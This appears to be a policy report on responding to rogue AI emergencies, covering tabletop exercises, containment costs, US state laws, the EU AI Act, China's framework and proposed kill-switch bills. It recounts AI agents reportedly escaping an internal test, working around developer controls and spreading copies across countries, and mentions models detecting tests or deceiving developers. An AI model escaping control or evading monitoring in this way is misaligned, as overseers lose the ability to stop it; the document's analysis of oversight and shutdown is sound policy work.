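During the first day, governments join in. The security company has told CISA, which alerts its counterparts abroad. The Brazilian authorities can press the cloud company to act or seek a court order. Government AI institutes can study a captured copy and tell other countries what to look for. The incident is moving from Class 0 towards Class 1, because stopping it now takes coordinated action in several places. If each of the three countries had an independent 80% chance of removing its copies within a day, the chance that all three would succeed is only about 51%:

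0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

By calling early, the company also tells governments who is responsible. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war requiring an assertive response, but that if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly confront China and get its help at the same time. A company that stays silent for a day out of fear could therefore push two governments towards a confrontation. In July 2026, about a week passed between the main attack on Hugging Face and the first contact between the two companies.

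By the end of the first week, most of the work is removal and recovery. The cloud companies search saved disk images and other customers' accounts for dormant copies. The hospitals restore records from backups that predate the break-in, reconnect in stages and treat the patients whose appointments they cancelled. If copies keep reappearing, ministers could ask network operators to block whole data centres, which would also cut off innocent customers. Nothing in this scenario would justify shutting down a power grid. The cyber agencies in the affected countries should each confirm that the incident is over, because the security company shouldn't decide that alone.

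### What people have practised

Governments and researchers have rehearsed the decisions much more than the technical measures.

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| Crisis decisions by senior officials | Rehearsed in discussion exercises in the United States and Europe |
| Sharing incident information between companies and agencies | Rehearsed in two CISA exercises |
| Alert channel between the United States and China | Agreed in September 2026 |
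| Targeted shutdown of infected robots, vehicles and control systems | Discussed in RAND's exercises, where participants doubted the US government could do it well |
| International teams of technical experts for AI emergencies | Proposed |
| Emergency shutdown of power or national networks to stop an AI system | Proposed |

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers two exercises with industry, federal agencies and international partners. According to CISA, the first, in June 2024, supported work on a playbook for coordinating responses to AI security incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues,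 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

AI companies are making plans too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) described the industry's worst-case preparations in October. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies running scenarios in which a runaway AI system causes havoc. If companies rehearse without the government, each side may wrongly assume the other will make the first call.

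These exercises are good at revealing missing information. In all four of RAND's runs on rogue agents, participants wanted to shut down the infected systems but did not know which to shut down or whether the government could do so. The exercises are weak evidence about what would work. Each run lasted two hours, and RAND's scenario determined how far the agents had spread. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. Participants did not have to find real servers or persuade a real cloud company to disconnect a paying customer.

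The Athens report concludes that many organisations' response capacity exists "on paper only", because staff have not practised the plans or tested their communication channels. It contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where exercises are mandatory and routine. A useful next step would be a small exercise with real equipment. For example, a government could run a harmless program on rented servers in three countries and time how long the authorities take to find and stop every copy.

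### Making drastic measures less costly

Some measures are so harmful that leaders might refuse them even in a real emergency. A long power cut stops water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment, and a network shutdown could leave food in warehouses because nobody can process the orders. Reserves of food and medicine, backup electricity and manual ways of working would help keep a country's essential services running, as a tested fallback does for a hospital.

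Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of containment only when the incident would do about as much damage as the containment itself. That is reasonable if the containment is almost certain to work. If it costs *C* and has a probability *p* of ending the incident, it is worthwhile only when the further damage it would prevent exceeds *C*/*p*. Suppose a shutdown costs $5 billion and has a 20% chance of working:

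$5 billion ÷ 0.2 = $25 billion

If better backups reduced the cost of the shutdown to $2 billion, the threshold would fall to $10 billion. They would also reduce the damage from a false alarm.

Food may be the easiest place to start. Researchers have studied how to feed people after global catastrophes, but Gruetzemacher writes that no state has used this work to become more resilient. Medical supplies and power need similar attention. Participants in RAND's exercises also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care in case the main ones were beyond repair.

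A second kind of resilience is meant to keep it possible for people to regain control. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a signed authorisation, which the hardware would check. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no one can bypass over a network. Both measures rely on physical or mathematical limits, so they might hold even against a system much more capable than its designers. Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter an AI system from trying to take control. That is much less certain, since it assumes the system weighs its chances of success and is cautious when they are poor.

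### Are the scenarios too speculative?

Nobody has seen an AI system take over infrastructure in several countries and survive efforts to remove it. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* calls loss of control hypothetical but argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make it a security priority. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate. Some governments already plan for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Their inclusion in the plan doesn't show how likely the worst case is.

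The Athens participants disagreed about how much to do before there is more evidence. Some wanted deployers to plan for plausible incidents in advance because certain harms are irreversible. Others thought such requirements were burdensome, speculative and hard to sustain politically, and preferred to build capacity in response to actual incidents. Given the uncertainty, the American think tank CNAS (2025) takes a middle position, favouring greater awareness among policymakers and a speedy response.

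The 2026 break-ins support preparing for smaller emergencies, in which a victim needs another company's help. But the developers could still stop their models, so these incidents provide little evidence about a system that could survive a national effort to remove it. Governments can therefore justify contact lists, severity levels and exercises on current evidence, because these measures cost little and would also help with ordinary cyberattacks. The same is true of food reserves and hospital generators. Jackson (2026) makes a related case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. Governments would need much stronger evidence to justify a system for shutting down a country's networks, because it would be expensive and dangerous in itself.

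### When the response could do more harm

Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. The measures might also fail. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI system that has spread around the world, and that one country acting alone at short notice would take a large risk and probably achieve too little. If so, a government could cause a humanitarian disaster without stopping the AI system. This is the best reason to reserve such measures for a threat to humanity as a whole, as Gruetzemacher does, and to plan mostly for narrower measures.

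The power to disconnect systems could be abused. Participants in two of RAND's exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches in many networked products. An attacker who took control of the switches could cause the blackout they were meant to prevent, and a government could use them against protesters. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends that emergency powers activate under conditions defined beforehand, with judicial limits and strict transparency. Governments could also make each use of these powers expire after a few days unless a court or parliament renewed it.

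Public messages can also do harm. Some participants in RAND's exercises thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. In the European exercises, officials preferred to give specific, practical information to the people most exposed rather than issue broad warnings or say nothing.

### The gap between countries

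Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could manage a major cross-border incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, but does not explain how governments would cooperate. In the European exercises, negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Shamir and colleagues also found that officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

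Chatham House recommends negotiating agreements before they are needed. The United States drafted an amendment to phase down a group of greenhouse gases years before governments were ready to adopt it in Kigali in 2016, and having the draft made agreement faster. A similar AI agreement could specify which servers a country would disconnect at another's request, what evidence it would need, and who would compensate customers after a mistake. Chatham House also suggests international rapid-response teams, starting among allies whose AI institutes already work together.

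The report recommends systems that let countries exchange information even if their laws differ. Some Athens participants wanted common rules so that companies could not move to the least demanding country, while others doubted that governments with different tolerances for risk would agree on any. For the agent in three countries, Brazil's cyber agency being able to read and trust an American alert would matter more than both countries defining "incident" the same way.

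In all four of RAND's exercises, participants wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent. The United States and China have begun to set up such a link. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to statements from both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

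According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements a week later still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Mistrust could also discourage either side from using it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition between the two countries and accusations of AI theft. A warning that a model has escaped also reveals something about what the model can do and how poorly its developer guarded it. The governments could make alerts easier to send by agreeing that sending one is not an admission of fault and that it need only include what the other side must know to protect itself, such as the addresses of the servers involved. They could then send a harmless test message every week to check that someone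 is staffing the channel.

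## What laws in force already require

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already apply to developers of the most capable models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws mostly require large developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. None requires a developer to be able to shut a model down or lets the state restrict a dangerous one. The European Commission can tell a developer to withdraw a model, but as of early December 2026 there was no public report of it doing so.

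The grid operator, which only uses another company's model, would have no duties under any of the three state laws.

### The four laws compared

The table's rows from "Published framework" to "Shutdown capability" cover duties that apply before any harm occurs, while the reporting deadline applies only after an incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
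|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
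| Published framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | The Code requires a framework, but not full publication |
| Risk assessment | By the company's own method; summary published with each new model | As California | As California | The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No annual audit; the Code calls for outside model evaluations, with exceptions |
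| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | As California | As California | No equivalent summaries |
| Shutdown capability | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not expressly required for models |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York | "Without undue delay" in the Act; as little as two days in the Code |
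| Government power to restrict a model | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the same events count in all three states.

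### Following the company's own rules

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also explain how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around its monitoring. The company must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

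The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk or list the safeguards a model needs. A developer that promises in its framework to test its hard stop every month breaks the law if it skips a month, while one that promises a test every five years can go four years without testing and still comply. Careful companies therefore take on more legal risk than careless ones, which gives every company a reason to promise less. Publication partly counters this, because customers and journalists can compare the promises.

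A developer can also change its rules without anyone's approval, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. SB 53 had taken effect less than two months before and did not prevent the change. METR's policy director worried that without fixed thresholds, risk could rise so gradually that no single step would cause alarm.

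SB 53's other duties that apply before any harm occurs are mostly about disclosure. When a large developer summarizes its risk assessments for a new model, it must state how far outsiders took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and may not punish them for going to the attorney general. It must also send summaries about internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

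New York's law is slightly stricter. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the revised text, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to run the scheme. The office can write further rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could add duties without passing a new law.

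A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and three contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the office receiving the statement has no stated power to reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of any fees it owes. The penalty comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The contacts may be the most useful part of the statement in an emergency, although the law doesn't require them to be reachable at night.

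Smaller developers of frontier models have fewer duties, but they must report critical safety incidents. The main penalty clause in each of the three state laws names only large developers, so it is unclear what a smaller developer would risk by failing to report an incident.

### The shutdown duty that California rejected

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a frontier model and to build the means to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that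 posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so its shutdown duty never became law. His stated objections were to the bill's general approach. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still covers models based on their size.

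After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. SB 53 follows those recommendations by relying on transparency. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed two additions that would have restored a little of SB 1047. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and to undergo annual audits from 2030, but the enacted law includes neither requirement.

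The closest remaining provision is the duty to describe how the company approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer can do that without saying whether it has a hard stop that works. Disclosing this would have been a very small burden, and it would have helped customers such as the grid operator, who need to know what the developer could do if their own controls failed.

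### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* deals with several of the problems with voluntary assessments. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It sees unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within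 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks compliance, including whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that promised to test its hard stop every five years could pass. The auditor must assess internal controls in detail and may recommend improvements to compliance procedures, but the law does not require an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer may also make the auditor's work difficult by requiring it to read documents on the developer's premises and restricting note-taking and copying to protect secrets. An auditor can manage under these limits when reviewing a 40-page policy, but it would need to run its own analysis to look for gaps in millions of monitoring records.

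A developer that refused to hire an auditor would risk a fine of $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later violations. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of the total. Public embarrassment may deter developers more than the fine does.

### Reporting after an incident

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has escaped control and shut down part of a region's power network, killing several people. The damage to the network is irreversible, and more people may die. The company sells the model in all three states and has signed the EU Code. Its deadlines would be:

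| Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An appropriate public safety authority, under each of the state laws | 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March |
| The EU's AI Office, under the Code | Wednesday 3 March |
| New York and Illinois | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |

The 24-hour rule is the only one of these fast enough to help much with a spreading emergency. In the earlier example of an agent in three countries, the 20 remaining copies could double every 12 hours, reaching 80 after 24 hours and 1,280 after 72. The slower reports are more useful for investigation and for warning other companies.

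All three states list four kinds of reportable "critical safety incident". Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only when they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

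Under these definitions, a developer might not have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The agents did work around OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could dispute whether they used "deceptive techniques" and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws also exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion may not cover a test of hacking ability, but the wording is open to dispute.

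The EU Code fits such a case better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

The public will at first learn little from the incident reports that companies send to states. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents from 1 January 2027. New York's office must do so from 2028, and the Illinois agency must start by 2029. Until these summaries appear, outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies are reporting everything they should.

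### The European Union's duties and powers

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

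Signatories write a safety framework before they put a model on the market. They define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must describe capabilities that current models have not reached. They also estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest tier, so that the authorities have time to plan. As in California, the companies write these frameworks themselves, but the Act also requires them to mitigate the risks, so the Commission could object to a weak framework even if the company followed it perfectly.

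The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with informal discussions, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these fail, it can request information, demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards and impose fines. The law firm WSGR lists a fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million.

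Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is also meant to end use by customers who already have the model. Although the article calls these requests, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer that refuses one could be fined.

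The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting any measure. If the developer offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The dialogue is optional, so the AI Office could skip it in an emergency. The Commission has to evaluate a model before it can demand particular risk reductions, but Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

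These powers work best against a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can block European customers. Neither a recall nor a shutdown by the developer would remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The measures apply to the EU market, so they would probably not stop a developer in California from continuing to use the model internally.

The Commission has used its milder powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned the power to recall models when asked about OpenAI's agents. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

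In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the summer's break-ins. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

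Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. A likely difficulty is that its duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and most ran on research models. If the Act does not cover such tests, the Commission could not use its strongest powers in the setting where the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

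The AI Office may also be short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 16 November the Office was briefing the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work, and also mentions calls from civil society for full enforcement.

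Few other governments have comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every body that could test a model lacked the power to act on what it found.

### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, issued guidance that applies these phases to generative AI. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper updates one from November 2025, suggest what to add for catastrophic risks:

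| Phase | Existing guidance to AI companies | Proposed additions |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Prepare before an emergency | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards planned for each |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, automatically where possible | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; a watch on computing providers for rogue copies |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly | Suspend public and internal access to critically dangerous models |
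| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess the response | Investigations that do not assign blame; regular exercises |

The paper concludes that China has a workable structure for emergencies but lacks developed measures to prevent an AI catastrophe during research and development. China's AI rules mainly concern content and ordinary security. A recommended national standard covers 31 risks, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices. A draft from February 2024 also mentioned AI systems that copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons.

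Since 2023, China has required companies to register their models and pass a security assessment before releasing generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The American states have no such requirement. Zhang and colleagues propose making approval depend on tests for dangerous capabilities and on a safety framework with thresholds. This would use an existing review, but the results would depend on the quality of the tests and on who set the thresholds.

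The Chinese government can also act quickly without a special law. In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. China's cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators soon moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This response applied to organisations that deploy the agent, whereas the American state laws do not cover deployers.

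### The case for and against relying on transparency

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a response to uncertainty. If legislators act too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, society may be unprepared for serious harm. SB 53 lets AI companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. The government can then check their claims and use what it learns to write better laws. One of the report's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

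There is a good argument for at least requiring companies to publish safety frameworks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies promised to do so, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight have not. A legal duty applies to companies that would otherwise publish nothing, and it lets the attorney general sue those that break their promises.

SB 53 provides weaker checks than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests. It tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not empower it to inspect a company or test a model. The Carnegie report calls for better evaluation and for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies recursive self-improvement as a challenge the state has yet to address, and says that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject.

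Zhang and colleagues argue that frameworks companies write themselves work best for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that companies may hide or underreport bad results. When a deployment could cause a catastrophe, the lessons from experience may also come too late.

In the debate over SB 53, opponents of regulation made nearly the reverse argument, that the evidence was too thin to justify rules and that early safeguards might hold back innovation. This objection was stronger against SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, than against SB 53, which mainly requires documents and reports. The break-ins of 2026 have also weakened it by showing that models could cause harm outside a laboratory.

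Businesses also object to having a different law in each state. Wiley describes New York's reporting deadline as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law. So far the differences are small. A developer that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and much of the laws' wording is identical. Each law lets equivalent federal rules replace its incident reporting requirements. Illinois also lets a federal law replace its other requirements, but only if that law includes independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

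## Drafting a shutdown duty and an emergency order

The three state laws include neither a shutdown duty nor an emergency order, but several American proposals from 2026 would add one or both. A shutdown duty requires a company to keep a working way to stop its model. An emergency order is a government instruction to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. A law containing both needs to specify who is covered, what they must be able to stop, what triggers an order, who issues it, how long it lasts and what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

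### The proposals and how far they have got

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, as H.R. 9917. Its 15 pages deal almost entirely with stopping AI systems, so it is the best text for working through the clauses. Lieu says the country needs the law to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

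Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists requirements for model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. These requirements would give the government more information about a dangerous model but no power to stop it. Obernolte argues that regulation has to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

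*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

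The proposals California published on 18 November are recommendations, not a bill. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown duty in 2024. His executive order of September 2026 revived the idea after the summer's break-ins, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

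| Proposal | Latest step | Power to stop a model | State safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a listed incident | No general override |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | None in the sponsors' summary | Uniform national standards |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Government could block unsafe models | Overridden |
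| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Government, with a court's agreement | Some overridden |
| California's recommendations | Published 18 November | State, in an emergency | Strengthened |

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. California may move sooner, as Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

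### Coverage

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a company only if it offers the technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism" and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes downloadable weights might not be covered, although the government would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions. A company that launched its first model in January and earned $2 billion by November would not be covered until the next calendar year.

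The bill could also apply to companies that did not build the model. A software firm that earns $500 million from a product built on another company's model might need to be able to shut that model down, even though it runs on the developer's servers. The firm can cut off its own customers but needs the developer's help to do anything more. A better clause would give each company a duty to stop what it controls and to secure, by contract, other companies' help in stopping the rest.

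California's recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies, while the FRONTIER Act's requirements would vary with the developer's size. Neither approach is ideal for a shutdown duty. Revenue indicates what a company can afford, but a ten-person company with a dangerous model needs a shutdown switch more than a large company whose model sorts photographs.

### A hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal that circulated in November, would instead set safeguards according to the level of danger. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards required for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real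 incidents and publish them within six months.

The proposal is modeled on two systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories, according to whether an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, across the site or only close by. Biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, specify the containment a laboratory needs for a particular microbe. In both systems, a manager who knows the category or level can look up the precautions.

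A shutdown law could use such a scale directly. At the lowest level, the law might only require a company to be able to suspend an abusive customer. At the highest, it might require a stop that takes effect within 60 seconds and is tested with an official present.

However, a nuclear facility's category depends mainly on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. A model's capabilities must be inferred from tests, and the model may detect that it is being tested. The danger also depends on what the model is connected to, so the scale needs one rating for the model and another for the deployment. The stricter rating should determine the safeguards.

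The proposal would also place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities, and would review safeguards while a model is being built. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they would work for the government. But the proposal doesn't specify whether an examiner could halt a training run or only report on it, and it contains no emergency order. Its penalties concern military and intelligence AI. Contractors could be liable for the resulting harm if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings.

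### The ability to stop, and tests of it

The Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. A company that can suspend selected users may be able to obey an order without cutting off the hospitals it serves. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone because it could not separate the users covered by the government's order from the rest.

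The list doesn't mention training. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including stopping training, before it began training. The Kill Switch Act's phrase "shut down such technology" might cover a training run, but a company could dispute that during an emergency. Since agents have misbehaved during training and testing, the law should explicitly cover both.

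The bill also sets no time limit for a shutdown to take effect and does not expressly require tests. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, to issue the binding rule within 90 days of enactment and voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. Companies might therefore have to build their shutdown switches three months before the government publishes its standards for them.

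California's word "verified" implies that somebody checks, and the state is preparing people who could do so. Newsom has now signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on AI auditors, and has ordered state agencies to speed up the work. A testing clause could be short:

*A covered company must test each stop every 90 days and after any material change, in the presence of an independent observer, and report the measured time to the agency.*

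The independent observer is important because the company would otherwise be reporting on whether its own shutdown switch works. Measuring how long each shutdown takes lets the agency notice if the process slows, for example from 40 seconds in spring to six minutes in autumn.

### What triggers an order

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The four kinds of covered incident are sabotage of a shutdown, serious unintended harm (10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage), concealment, and loss of control.

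The bill would probably not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definitions of a covered incident and of loss of control, and the attack began in a test. The break-in otherwise sounds like loss of control, since the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend and worked around its controls. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

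It may matter less that most of the agents ran on research models that customers could not use. OpenAI would qualify as a covered company because of the models it sells, and the definition of covered technology depends on the cost of the computing power, not on whether a model has been released. Still, the revenue test refers to "such technology", so a lawyer could argue that each model has to qualify separately. A drafter could settle both points by expressly covering unreleased models and ending the exception for tests once a system reaches a computer that the tester has no permission to use.

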